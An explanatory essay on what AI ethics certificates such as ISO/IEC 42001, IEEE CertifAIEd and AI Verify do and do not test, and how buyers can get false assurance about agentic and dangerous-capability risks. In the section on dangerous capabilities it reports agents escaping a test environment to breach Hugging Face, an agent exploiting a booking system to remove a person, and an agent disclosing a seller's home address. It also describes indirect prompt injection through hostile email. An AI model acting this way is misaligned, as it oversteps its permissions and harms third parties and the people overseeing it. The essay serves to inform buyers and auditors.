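# What AI ethics certificates leave untested, and when they give false assurance about dangerous capabilities and agents

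## What AI ethics certificates are and how they could mislead

An AI ethics certificate is a document in which a third party attests that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets criteria such as fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Companies seek certificates to win customers, and customers use them to judge products they cannot inspect themselves. Most certificates have little or nothing to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, or with what an AI system does once it can act on its own.

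A hypothetical property-management firm wants an AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks through email, databases and other tools with little supervision. The vendor's website displays a "responsible AI" seal and links to a certificate. The office manager confirms that the certificate is genuine, then lets the agent send email from the firm's account and change tenants' records. The auditors may well have checked that the vendor has an AI policy, a named person in charge of it and a procedure for assessing risks, but they did not have to find out what the agent does when an incoming email contains instructions from a stranger. Whether the manager made a mistake depends on what she thought the certificate covered and whether she would have granted the same access without it.

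### Who writes the criteria and who checks the auditor

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) defines certification broadly, as attesting that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. The applicant controls the thing being examined and asks for the certificate. An assessor examines it, a certifier issues the certificate, and an audience relies on the certificate. In the property firm's case, the vendor is the applicant and the office manager is the audience. One organisation can be both assessor and certifier. An applicant can also certify itself, which creates a conflict of interest, though outside audits and legal liability can reduce it.

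Certification is meant to carry information from insiders to outsiders. Some qualities of an AI system, which Cihon and colleagues call credence attributes, show up only over many observations. Fairness is one: a single customer will rarely see enough decisions to judge it, but an organised third party can collect them. Potemkin attributes, such as how much testing a developer did before release, stay hidden from outsiders however long they watch. Certification can work well for both. Studies of ISO 14001, a certificate for environmental management, found that certified firms tend to have the practices in question, and that firms with those practices perform better environmentally. These findings are evidence only about environmental management.

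The best-known AI certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO writes standards but does not certify organisations or issue certificates. Separate firms, called certification bodies, carry out the audits. These firms can themselves be accredited, which ISO's *How to become a certification body* describes as an independent check that a certification body works to international standards. The accreditor is usually the country's national accreditation body. For example, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, BSI, a British certification body, audits organisations against the standard, and UKAS, the British accreditation body, accredits BSI to do so.

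Accreditors' criteria for this work are in a separate standard. iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* lists its contents, including how long an audit should take, how to choose the audit team, when to suspend or withdraw a certificate, and a template for the certificate. The Global Accreditation Cooperation sits above the national bodies. According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, it began work on January 1, 2026, and manages the arrangements by which accreditors in different countries recognise one another.

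However, ISO lets each certification body decide whether to seek accreditation, so certificates to the same standard can come from accredited or unaccredited bodies. The Cloud Security Alliance notes "undeniable confusion" on this point in *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*. A buyer can look a certificate up in IAF CertSearch, which lists only accredited certificates. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* recommends this database.

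All of this bears on whether the auditor did the job properly, but it doesn't expand what the auditor has to check. If the criteria never mention cyberattacks, supervising the auditor better won't add them to the audit.

Singapore has built a similar layer for firms that test AI software, and its sponsors are unusually frank about the limits. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government agency IMDA, accredited its first five testing firms in October 2026. IMDA's chief executive said that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* page adds that accreditation does not guarantee that an AI system is safe, and that the assessment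 leaves out later updates, emergent risks and risks from integration with third-party systems. The property firm's agent depends almost entirely on such integration, because it works through an email account and a tenant database.

### Certificates for organisations, systems and people

A buyer can avoid a good deal of confusion by asking what the certificate is a certificate *of*.

A management-system certificate attests that an organisation has certain procedures and follows them, but it does not cover how any product behaves. In 2021, Cihon and colleagues surveyed seven AI certification programmes and proposals and found schemes for systems, individuals and organisations, but none for managing the development process. ISO/IEC 42001 filled that gap at the end of 2023.

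A system certificate concerns a particular product, which sounds closer to what the office manager wants to know. But the assessors still examine the product only against the scheme's criteria, usually for a stated use and as it was at the time.

Certificates for people are further removed from the AI product itself. The IEEE professional certificate in AI ethics requires at least a year of work experience with AI, training and an exam. Cihon and colleagues rated certificates for individuals low, both on how accurately they describe their holders and on how much they advance ethical AI. They argued that knowledge of methods for fairness or explanation goes out of date quickly and that moral character is hard to test. These certificates show that a vendor's staff have been trained, but they don't certify its product.

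The public mostly sees a certification label, a mark or seal showing that a certificate exists, rather than these documents. The certificate includes a scope statement naming the organisation, products and activities examined, but this seldom fits on a seal. Consumers also see infocards, which present information about a chatbot but, unlike certification labels, do not indicate that anyone passed an assessment. Singapore Business Review's *IMDA launches infocard standard for AI chatbot transparency* (2026) reported that IMDA published an infocard standard in July 2026 to help people who use AI chatbots.

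### ISO/IEC 42001: procedures

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes its structure. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the binding requirements, which cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, evaluation and improvement. They follow the plan-do-check-act cycle also used in ISO's standards for quality and information security. An organisation must assess its AI risks and the impact of systems that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Another annex lists sources of risk specific to AI, such as model drift (a decline in performance as conditions change) and lack of explainability.

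The standard does not cover the AI system's behaviour. The Cloud Security Alliance points out in *Understanding ISO 42001 responsible AI governance in an evolving regulatory landscape* that the standard does not regulate outputs or mandate any technical approach. This design is defensible because many AI failures come from unclear accountability, weak oversight or a lack of monitoring, and an auditor can check for those problems whether at a bank or a hospital. The drawback is that the standard does not itself define which risks are unacceptable. Dhiman observes that context, contracts or the law must define them.

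So certification can still include an examination of dangerous capabilities. One vendor might list them in its own risk assessment, which would give the auditors something to follow up, while another with an equally valid certificate might never have thought of them. A buyer cannot tell from the certificate alone which kind of vendor she is dealing with.

The audit has two stages. NSAI, Ireland's standards authority, first reviews the design of the organisation's controls and discusses any gaps. It then evaluates whether the management system is in place, works and conforms to the standard. The audit's base length depends on how many staff work on AI, and is adjusted for the organisation and its AI systems. The certificate lasts three years. In the second and third years, the auditors return for what the Cloud Security Alliance calls abbreviated reviews, which concentrate on Clauses 8 to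 10 and sample the Annex A controls. Renewal requires another full audit.

During a certificate's three-year life, a vendor whose product is built on another company's model could replace that model several times and still have exactly the procedures that the auditors approved. This is consistent with the certificate, which covers the procedures rather than the model. However, Dhiman warns that the gap between the standard and agentic AI is widening, and finds the same gap in the EU's AI Act and in the main voluntary American framework.

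### IEEE CertifAIEd: four criteria for a product

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, runs a programme called CertifAIEd, which, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, certifies products. It now covers four areas: transparency (clear and explainable choices in design and operation), accountability (human oversight and responsibility for outcomes), algorithmic bias (unfair or harmful outputs) and privacy (personal data and identity).

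IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* describes how a product gets the mark. An authorised assessor meets the applicant to agree on the scope. They draw up a profile of the ethical risks and rewards, which the assessor uses to select the criteria that apply. The applicant collects the evidence, with feedback from the assessor, and writes a "Case for Ethics" arguing that the product conforms. A certifier then reviews the case independently, issues the certificate and adds the product to a public registry.

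Because the criteria depend on the product's profile, two products with the same mark may have met different criteria. The applicant also supplies the evidence. Drawing on research into older certificates, Cihon and colleagues recommended that assessors gather their own evidence rather than rely only on the applicant's documents, since applicants have reason to present themselves favorably. The certifier's separate review offers some protection, but the certifier mainly reviews a file.

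The product certificate covers less than a buyer might guess. IEEE describes it as an assessment of "ethics governance" while the system is being designed and implemented. IEEE's usual example is the City of Vienna, the first city to earn the mark. The description gives no period of validity, so a buyer has to ask how old a certificate is and whether the product has changed since.

The mark has a broad public name, "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI". Cihon and colleagues reviewed CertifAIEd's forerunner while the IEEE was still developing it, and suggested separate marks for transparency, accountability and bias, which would at least show buyers which areas someone had examined. The IEEE grants a single mark and promises developers "peace of mind" with it.

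### AI Verify: a testing framework that buyers may take for a certificate

Singapore's AI Verify is a framework with open-source software that anyone may use. Either a system's developer or an outside auditor can do the assessment. It is not strictly a certification scheme, though a seller can easily make it sound like one. IMDA and Singapore's privacy regulator launched it in 2022 for older kinds of AI, and an update in May 2025 extended it to generative AI.

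AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has eleven principles and 106 process checks, including 17 for safety, 15 for transparency, 14 each for security and accountability, 6 for fairness, and only one for explainability. Each check names an outcome, a process that should bring it about, and the evidence that would show it. For one transparency check, the outcome is that users learn what they need to know about the system, the process is to write an in-house policy on communication with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document.

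The AI Verify Foundation's older *AI Verify Sample Report* explains "safety" as meaning that the company has carried out an impact or risk assessment and has identified or mitigated the known risks. This is a sensible requirement, but a company can meet it and still miss a risk it never looked for, so seventeen checks under "safety" may be less reassuring than they look.

The process checks come with software tests. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the original toolkit tests traditional AI for fairness, explainability and robustness. A second tool, Project Moonshot, tests applications built on language models for inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (inputs written to make a model misbehave). The last two are fairly close to what worries the property firm. But a vendor can complete the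 process checks without running Moonshot, and testing a chatbot's answers does not test an agent that has access to a mailbox. Singapore's authorities evidently see a difference, since in October 2026 they published a separate starter kit for agents, which covers the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses and whether it stays within its permissions.

IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* page states that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a system is completely safe or free of bias. A buyer who hears that a product "was tested with AI Verify" should therefore ask who tested it and ask for the report.

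### Dangerous capabilities and agentic risk

These schemes largely leave out two kinds of danger. The gaps vary by scheme and by danger, so they need to be compared item by item.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A recent example is the ability to break into other organisations' computers. Chee reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped their testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, to complete a task. OpenAI had not intended the attack, but the agents were able to carry it out, and a person with bad intentions could use such a model.

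Agentic risk arises when an AI system acts through tools, accounts or other software, rather than only producing text. It doesn't require extraordinary ability. Chee describes an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. Any competent programmer could have done the same. The harm occurred because the agent had a goal, a way into the system and no one supervising it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes a model's output from an agent's decisions and actions. A company can check every sentence a model writes for bias and still know little about the agent's actions.

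The two dangers can occur together, as they did at Hugging Face, or separately. A model with no tools might explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, while a model with only ordinary skills can do damage if it has write access to a tenant database. These dangers also sometimes overlap with ethical problems. Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of a man selling something on Facebook Marketplace, and arranged a visit without telling the seller. This was clearly a privacy failure, and the agent caused it by acting. Applying privacy criteria to what the agent does, and not just to how the company stores data, might have caught it.

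### Three conditions for harmful false assurance

A certificate can leave out a danger and still be a good certificate, just as a food-hygiene certificate is useful without covering fire safety. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's data-ethics centre (CDEI), suggested voluntary certificates for matters such as fairness and explainability, alongside binding rules on safety and robustness. Where such rules exist and are enforced, a buyer loses little if her ethics certificate omits the dangers they cover. The omission causes harm only if three things happen.

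- **The certificate does not cover some danger.** Nothing in its criteria required anyone to examine it. This makes it an untested danger, even if the vendor happens to have tested for it privately.
- **A reader's confidence about that danger rises by more than the certificate justifies.** The excess is false assurance. Some rise may be fair, because a vendor that submits to audits might be more careful in general.
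- **A decision changes as a result.** The reader buys, grants access, skips a test or relaxes supervision, and would not have done so otherwise.

For example, suppose the office manager initially sees a 20% chance that the agent will send tenants' data to the wrong person within a year. After seeing the certificate, she lowers her estimate to 5%, but a careful reading of what the auditors examined would have lowered it only to 18%. The gap of 13 percentage points is false assurance. If she gives an agent full access only when she thinks the risk is below 10%, the certificate leads her to grant access wrongly. The false assurance would not have changed this decision if her limit had been 25%, which is above both estimates, or 3%, which is below both.

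The agent may then run for years without trouble, since a bad decision can turn out well. The conditions identify decisions based on unjustified confidence, but they don't show how often such decisions occur. A reader can verify the first condition by comparing documents. The second concerns what people believe, and no known study has directly measured whether an AI ethics certificate increases people's belief that they are safe from dangerous capabilities. For now, support for the second condition is inferred from experiments on trust and labels in general.

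The three conditions for false assurance don't require anyone to mislead, but safety-washing does. *Beware safety-washing*, a forum post, defines the term, modelled on "greenwashing", as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when this is not so. One tactic it lists is relevant to ethics certificates because it involves a company talking about "safety" when it means that its AI is unbiased and not hateful. The harms it names include a false sense of security and a weaker incentive to do the real work, since the company already has the customer's approval.

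A vendor that cites a fairness certificate when a customer asks about hacking is safety-washing, and is likely to give false assurance. Nobody did this in the property firm's story. The vendor truthfully reported a certificate, the auditors did what the standard requires, and the office manager assumed on her own that the certificate covered more than it did. A penalty for deception would not have applied to any of them.

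The usual account of how certificates fail does not cover this story either. Cihon and colleagues describe two failures: a certificate may misdescribe what it certifies, or meeting its criteria may not advance the scheme's goals. Their example of the first is "ethics washing", in which companies announce principles for the sake of reputation and do not act on them. They argue that accurate certification could reduce it, which seems right. But even if the vendor's certificate were accurate and its criteria improved how companies manage their AI, the office manager would still have given a mailbox to an agent that nobody had tested with a hostile email.

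## Reading a certificate against a list of dangers

The office manager at the property firm checked that the vendor's certificate was genuine and stopped there. With another hour or two and one email to the vendor, she could have learned that nobody had to test the agent with a hostile message. She didn't need technical training for this. She needed to do five things in order:

1. Find the scope statement.
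2. Work out whether the auditors examined an organisation, a product or a particular version of a model.
3. Get the criteria, and the statement of which controls the organisation applies.
4. Check the dates and list what has changed since the audit.
5. Write down the dangers that matter for the intended use, and mark each one as tested, covered only by a general duty to assess risk, or absent.

The first four steps are mostly clerical, but the fifth takes some judgment. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a good one to practise on because Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes a lot about dangers that the standard does not list. A reader can compare the certificate with those publications.

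### Where to find the scope statement

A certificate states its scope, usually in a sentence or two. Auditdata's *Certificate* (2026), which the Danish company publishes in full, is a fair sample of what a buyer should expect to receive. It gives the company's name, the standard, the scope, the dates and a code for verifying the document. The scope covers the company's use of AI to support the development, operation and improvement of its products, and its use of AI in consulting and internal work. It does not name any AI feature inside an Auditdata product. The certificate also says that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so a "certified" sticker on a product would go beyond what the certification body granted.

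Most buyers see an announcement first, and companies put the scope in odd places. In December 2025 the general counsel of ServiceNow, which sells software for running business workflows, announced the company's certificate in *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system* (Elmer, 2025). Elmer writes that the certification "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards and requirements", and that customers can confidently use the platform for their most critical workflows. A footnote limits the certification to the management system supporting ServiceNow AI, including agents and tools that use the company's own models or other companies'. It also gives ServiceNow's role (AI producer and provider) and the version and date of the document listing its controls. The footnote is a very good scope statement, but the main text is about capabilities rather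 than the system for managing them, so a buyer should copy the footnote into her file and ignore the rest.

In its announcement of January 13, 2025, Anthropic (2025) named the issuer, Schellman, and its accreditor, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, and referred readers to Anthropic's Trust Center for the certificate. The announcement does not include a scope statement.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the company's name, the standard with a general description, and the date October 21, 2025. It doesn't give a product, model version, scope or expiry date. The listed date is nine months after the announcement, so it can't be the date of the first certificate. It may only be when someone created or renewed the entry.

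Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* is better for checking whether a certificate is still in force, since the issuer maintains it and anyone can search it by company, certificate number or standard. To learn its scope, the buyer needs the certificate itself, which Anthropic's customers can request through its Trust Portal, according to its support site. The same support page lists the certificate under commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API (the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude), and refers users of the consumer products to another page. The separate pages are a good reason to check the scope, though they don't prove that it differs between the two groups of products.

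If a vendor refuses to send the scope statement, the buyer has learned only that the vendor has an AI management system for something, and she should give the certificate no weight as evidence about the product she wants.

### Organisation, product or model version

ISO/IEC 42001 certification always applies to a management system. The scope statement defines which part of the company's business that system covers, and companies choose very different scopes.

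Microsoft's certification has a narrow scope. Its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists two products, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which are assistants for office work. A Microsoft announcement covers certification for two more, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. A buyer of any other Microsoft product would need to check whether it is covered. IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite family of language models, according to Gauthier and Leist in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001 certification*. OpenAI's certification has the broadest scope. According to the company's *Security & privacy* page, the management system covers its consumer and business AI products and models, in its role as producer and provider.

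None of these descriptions includes a model's version number. The closest is IBM's, which specifies a model family. If a salesperson mentions "the certified model", these certificates do not identify which model that is.

A page from Sendbird, which sells AI agents for customer service, also makes this mistake in its headline, "Sendbird AI agent is ISO 42001 certified". Its opening sentence correctly gives the certificate to Sendbird. Anthropic's announcement is also correct in its first sentence, which gives the certification to "our AI management system".

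*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal structure for registering AI agents, distinguishes certifying a management system from examining what a particular AI system does. Under ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard, an accountant can examine whether a given system kept to its mandate. A buyer can ask whether anyone has done this. The property firm's agent, for example, might have a mandate to answer tenants' questions and never change a bank account number. A report on whether it kept to that mandate would be far more useful to the office manager than the certificate.

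### The criteria and the statement of applicability

The buyer also needs to know what the auditors were checking for. The standard costs money, but free summaries are good enough here. Schellman's *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024) goes through the binding clauses, 4 to 10. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) divides those clauses into the smallest requirements that an auditor could assess separately, which produces 159 questions. The audit is therefore substantial, but the questions are about the organisation. Surve and colleagues write that a positive answer to all of them would not validate the technical security or safety of the system being governed.

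The standard deals most directly with products in its annex of controls. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for holding the makers of language-model applications accountable, sorts these controls into policy, roles, impact assessment, lifecycle, data, transparency and relationships with third parties. An organisation need not apply all of them. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies and justifies leaving out the rest. The ServiceNow and Auditdata scope statements both give the version and date of this document, so a customer can ask for the version the auditors used.

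The controls for third-party relationships are worth reviewing whenever the vendor builds on someone else's model. If these controls were excluded, nobody had to check how the vendor chooses that model or responds when the supplier changes it.

Even a complete statement of applicability lists controls, while the buyer is interested in dangers. The entry "Impact assessment: applied" could refer to an assessment that covers hostile email in detail or one that omits it. The vendor's own risk assessment for the product would show which risks were considered. Vendors have a fair reason to keep that document private, since it describes their weaknesses. They have less reason to refuse a list of the risks it covers without the ratings, which is all a reader needs for marking.

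Vendors tend to display several certificates together. Anthropic's support page lists ISO 27001, for information security, and SOC 2 reports on internal controls beside ISO/IEC 42001, and OpenAI's page has a longer row of badges. For agents, the security certificates may not cover what the AI certificate leaves out. Darapaneni and colleagues explain why with "zero trust", a common approach in which a company verifies every request for access. Zero trust controls who can reach a resource but not what they do there, which the company could leave to employment contracts, training and the law when the users were human staff. The property firm's agent has a valid account and permission to read tenants' files. If a stranger's email leads it to forward one, every access check may still have worked perfectly.

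### What has changed since the audit

The dates on the Auditdata certificate are typical. The last audit visit was on April 2, 2026, and the certification body made its decision a week later. The first follow-up is due by April 9, 2027, and the certificate expires on April 8, 2029. A buyer who reads it on its last valid day may be relying on a full audit from three years earlier and the shorter yearly reviews since then.

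A certified product can change a lot between audits. Microsoft 365 Copilot was first certified in March 2025, and an independent auditor recertified it the following year with no failures and no suggestions for improvement. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that, between the two audits, Microsoft made GPT-5 the default model, added Anthropic's Claude models as an option, and brought Copilot Studio under the certified management system, which already covered two other systems.

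This is a good result for the management system, which is supposed to keep working when the models change. Microsoft reviews outside suppliers' security and privacy before adding their models, and customers' administrators can turn those models off. But the clean result isn't evidence that the new models behave like the old ones. Published descriptions of the scope also differ. Help Net Security counts three systems, while Microsoft's own overview lists two. When descriptions disagree, the buyer should go by the certificate and audit report, which Microsoft keeps on its Service Trust Portal.

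Anthropic has made many changes since January 2025, and its Transparency Hub, as updated in July 2026, lists some of the main ones. Anthropic published a new framework for severe risks in December 2025, revised its older one in February 2026, and gave selected organisations a model called Mythos Preview to scan their software for weaknesses. A model that can find such weaknesses for a defender is plainly relevant to the danger of cyberattacks, and auditors working in 2024 or early 2025 can't have examined how Anthropic handled the model. Later reviews may have, so the buyer should ask for the latest review as well as the certificate.

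### Choosing the dangers

A reader can't check a certificate against "AI risk" in general, so she has to start from a list of specific dangers, and several such lists already exist.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, from July 2025, names four dangers for the most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Developers' own lists are similar. Many publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic has two. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers the four dangers in the EU code and adds sabotage by an AI system under loss of control. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical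 and biological weapons, for misaligned systems (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and for automated research in key fields such as AI development. The EU code does not list automated research as a separate danger.

Agents need a different list of dangers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system that acts through tools may open files, retrieve passwords, run code or move money before any person steps in. It also discusses indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read, as with the hostile email in the property firm's story. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications, including the misuse of tools, the poisoning of an agent's memory with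 false information, and the execution of unsafe code. In its January 2026 framework for agentic AI, Singapore asks organisations to limit in advance an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.

Nobody needs to check all of these dangers. The office manager can strike out biological weapons, because connecting an agent to a mailbox doesn't affect that risk. A regulator deciding whether a new model may go on sale would keep weapons and might strike out mailbox permissions. To shorten the agent list, a buyer can use advice written for companies that provide agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The property firm's inventory would fill half a page. Its agent reads email from anyone, sends email in the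 firm's name, and reads and edits tenants' records. The dangers follow fairly directly from those entries.

### Tested, general duty or absent

The three marks need strict definitions, or else every certificate ends up with a row of ticks.

*Tested* means the criteria required someone to test the system for this danger and show the result. *General duty* means the criteria required the organisation to assess risks, which could have included this danger. *Absent* means the organisation could meet every criterion without anyone having a reason to raise the danger. Tests that the vendor chose to run beyond the criteria go in a separate column, because the certificate does not cover them.

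A test of what a model writes is not enough for the first mark when the model is used as an agent. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a review of 24 papers and official documents on agents, reports that a model's refusal to help in text does not reliably carry over to its use of tools. For example, a model can refuse in a chat to delete a record but delete it when given access to the database.

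A "tested" mark should also come with the conditions of the test. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the auditing firm Eticas, uses published results on how often one version of GPT-4 revealed people's email addresses that researchers had put into its input. The model revealed none when it was given no example to follow, but it revealed addresses in 51% of trials after one example of a model giving away an address, and in 84% after three. The model is old, so these rates are no guide to current products. But an auditor who ran only the first test could have honestly reported that the model did not leak addresses.

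Galdon Clavell and colleagues add that seven frameworks address this risk. All seven could apply to a system that leaks 84% of the time. The frameworks identify the risk, but someone still has to test the system for it.

### "AI safety" in Anthropic's announcement

For Anthropic's certificate, weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation, hostile instructions and misuse of tools all get the same mark, "general duty". ISO/IEC 42001 requires Anthropic to assess its AI risks, which could include any of these, but it does not require a test for any of them in particular.

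The announcement leaves a different impression. It says the certificate underscores Anthropic's "commitment to AI safety and responsible development" and expresses the hope that it will give partners and the public further assurance of that commitment. It lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements of the certified framework. It also says the certification builds on existing work, including the Responsible Scaling Policy. A reader who knows that policy as the document that sets thresholds for biological weapons could easily conclude that Schellman had checked those thresholds.

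Nothing in the announcement states this. An audited management system gives some support to a company's claim that it is committed to safety, and such an audit also covers procedures for testing and monitoring. The registry entry shows only that Anthropic has a certificate to this standard. Neither document is evidence that an auditor judged whether the thresholds were set at the right level or whether the tests for them were any good. The Transparency Hub makes the scope of certification a little less clear, because it describes external certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks" on a page where "framework" otherwise tends to mean the policies for severe risks. Anthropic could have added one sentence explaining that the certificate covers the management system and that the evidence on weapons and cyberattacks is elsewhere.

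There is a good deal of safety evidence outside the certificate. According to the hub, Anthropic assesses its frontier models against the four dangers in the EU code and publishes safety evaluation results with each new model family. Outside bodies have also tested its models, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a non-profit evaluator. Every three to six months, Anthropic issues a risk report that outside parties review. A reader who treated the certificate as a summary of everything the company does would therefore underestimate how much testing exists. The same misreading can also lead to the opposite error, false assurance.

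### Schemes against dangers

The table below applies the same marks to the three schemes a buyer is most likely to encounter. For contrast, the last column covers a frontier safety framework, which is not a certificate. In that column, "assessed by developer" means that Anthropic commits to assessing the danger. The marks reflect one reading of each scheme's published criteria, and another careful reader might change one or two of them.

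| Danger | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE CertifAIEd | AI Verify | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | General duty | Absent | General duty | Assessed by developer |
| Cyber offence | General duty | Absent | General duty | Assessed by developer |
| Loss of control | General duty | General duty, through human oversight | General duty | Assessed by developer |
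| Harmful manipulation | General duty | Absent | General duty | Assessed by developer |
| Hostile instructions in email or documents | General duty | General duty, where personal data could leak | General duty; adversarial prompts tested if the company ran Moonshot | Not a listed category |
| Misuse of tools or permissions | General duty | General duty, through human oversight | General duty | Not a listed category |
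| Poisoned memory | General duty | Absent | General duty | Not a listed category |

The ISO column has the same entry for every danger, so it can't help a buyer tell a careful vendor from a careless one. CertifAIEd has the most gaps because it can cover only dangers that fall under one of its four areas. The only test is in the AI Verify column. It is optional and covers a model's answers, not an agent's actions.

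The gaps in the last column's framework are in the rows about agents. Anthropic works on prompt injection and describes that work under cybersecurity on its hub, but the framework's list covers catastrophes, and forwarding a tenant file isn't a catastrophe. So someone buying an agent shouldn't rely on a frontier safety framework to cover everyday mishaps either.

A much larger comparison by Galdon Clavell and colleagues serves as a partial check. They compared 18 laws, standards and risk lists with eight categories of AI risk, and recorded whether each had a close match, a weak one or none. ISO/IEC 42001 has a close match for bias, privacy, reliability, governance, transparency, and security and misuse, but none for agentic AI. The EU's AI Act has a weak match for agentic AI. Three IEEE standards on ethical matters each match only their own subject, which is bias, privacy or transparency.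 The close matches for agents include OWASP's list, a profile from the Cloud Security Alliance and AIUC-1, a standard with controls specific to agents. All three date from 2025 or later. An audit of an agent under ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Act will therefore be partial, and the auditor should add one of the newer documents.

In this comparison, a standard gets a close match for a whole category if it closely matches any risk in it. The "security and misuse" category ranges from stolen model files to deliberate harm, so ISO's close match there doesn't show that the standard addresses weapons. Eticas's auditors did the matching by hand, call it tentative, and prefer to record a gap rather than a weak match. Eticas also sells audits, so it has a financial interest in finding gaps. Its "none" for ISO and agents means that the auditors found no control close enough to the risk, which is compatible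 with the general duty in the table above.

### Do the standards ignore agents?

These standards often don't mention agents, as critics sometimes complain, but it is wrong to conclude that they don't cover agents. The reasons affect how to use the third mark.

The AI Act is the clearest case. Nannini and colleagues confirm that the Act has no legal definition of "agent" and that the draft European standards written to support it don't use the word as a formal category. They regard this as deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their design. An agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes operating with varying levels of autonomy and producing outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The draft standard on risk management also requires companies to take a system's level of autonomy into account, so a company that sells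 a high-risk agent and ignores its autonomy would fall short of that draft.

Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, is in a similar position. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), it acknowledges that agentic AI has no formal legal definition but still warns about agents with too broad a purpose, agents with access to more personal data than they need, and a rapid growth in automated decisions. The first two warnings apply to the tenant database.

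Gaps in a standard's wording still matter, mainly because they leave out detail and take time to fill. Nannini and colleagues reviewed the draft European standards as of January 2026. Only the quality management draft had been through public consultation, and the standards bodies aimed to finish the set in the last quarter of 2026. Those bodies have publicly recognised that agents need attention, and the cybersecurity draft covers a subject that includes attacks through an agent's tools. But OWASP's list came out too late for the drafters to use. The EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specific to agents by early 2026, and The Future Society, a non-profit, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

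The law is still strict, even though it doesn't use the word. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

ISO's standards fall short less in their vocabulary than in their technical detail. Koch and Wellbrock examined ISO/IEC 42001, four related ISO standards and the American government's risk framework. They found that these documents set out what an organisation should govern and monitor, but don't specify where in the software an approval limit applies, how to block an unsafe use of a tool, or what records would let someone reconstruct a disputed action. The office manager's worry is about this kind of gap. A policy that "agents must not disclose personal data" is reasonable, but the organisation still needs a way to block an email that would break it.

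It is also unsafe to infer that agents were tested because a certificate mentions them. ServiceNow's scope statement names agents, and Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* page names Agentforce, the company's product for building them. In both cases the auditors still assessed a management system, so every row for these products would get the same mark as before. Naming agents in the scope does show that the company's procedures are supposed to apply to them. A buyer can check for that by searching the certificate for the word "agent", but she should then read the criteria.

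### The case for a standard without a list

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can fairly object to reading it against a list of dangers. The standard deliberately has no such list. One written in 2023 would probably have left out agents with mailboxes, while a duty to assess risks also covers dangers that emerge later. That duty can be enforced. If a vendor sells an agent that reads email from strangers, and its risk assessment never considers hostile instructions, a competent auditor can ask why and find the assessment inadequate. The vendor could in principle lose its certificate over a danger the standard does not name. On this view, the mark "general duty" gives the standard too little credit.

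The objection is right about what auditors may do, but a buyer can't tell from the certificate whether they did it. Auditors can also consider a danger without anyone testing for it. For example, a vendor can satisfy them by identifying hostile email as a risk, recording that it considers the risk low, and putting someone in charge of it, without anyone sending the agent a hostile message.

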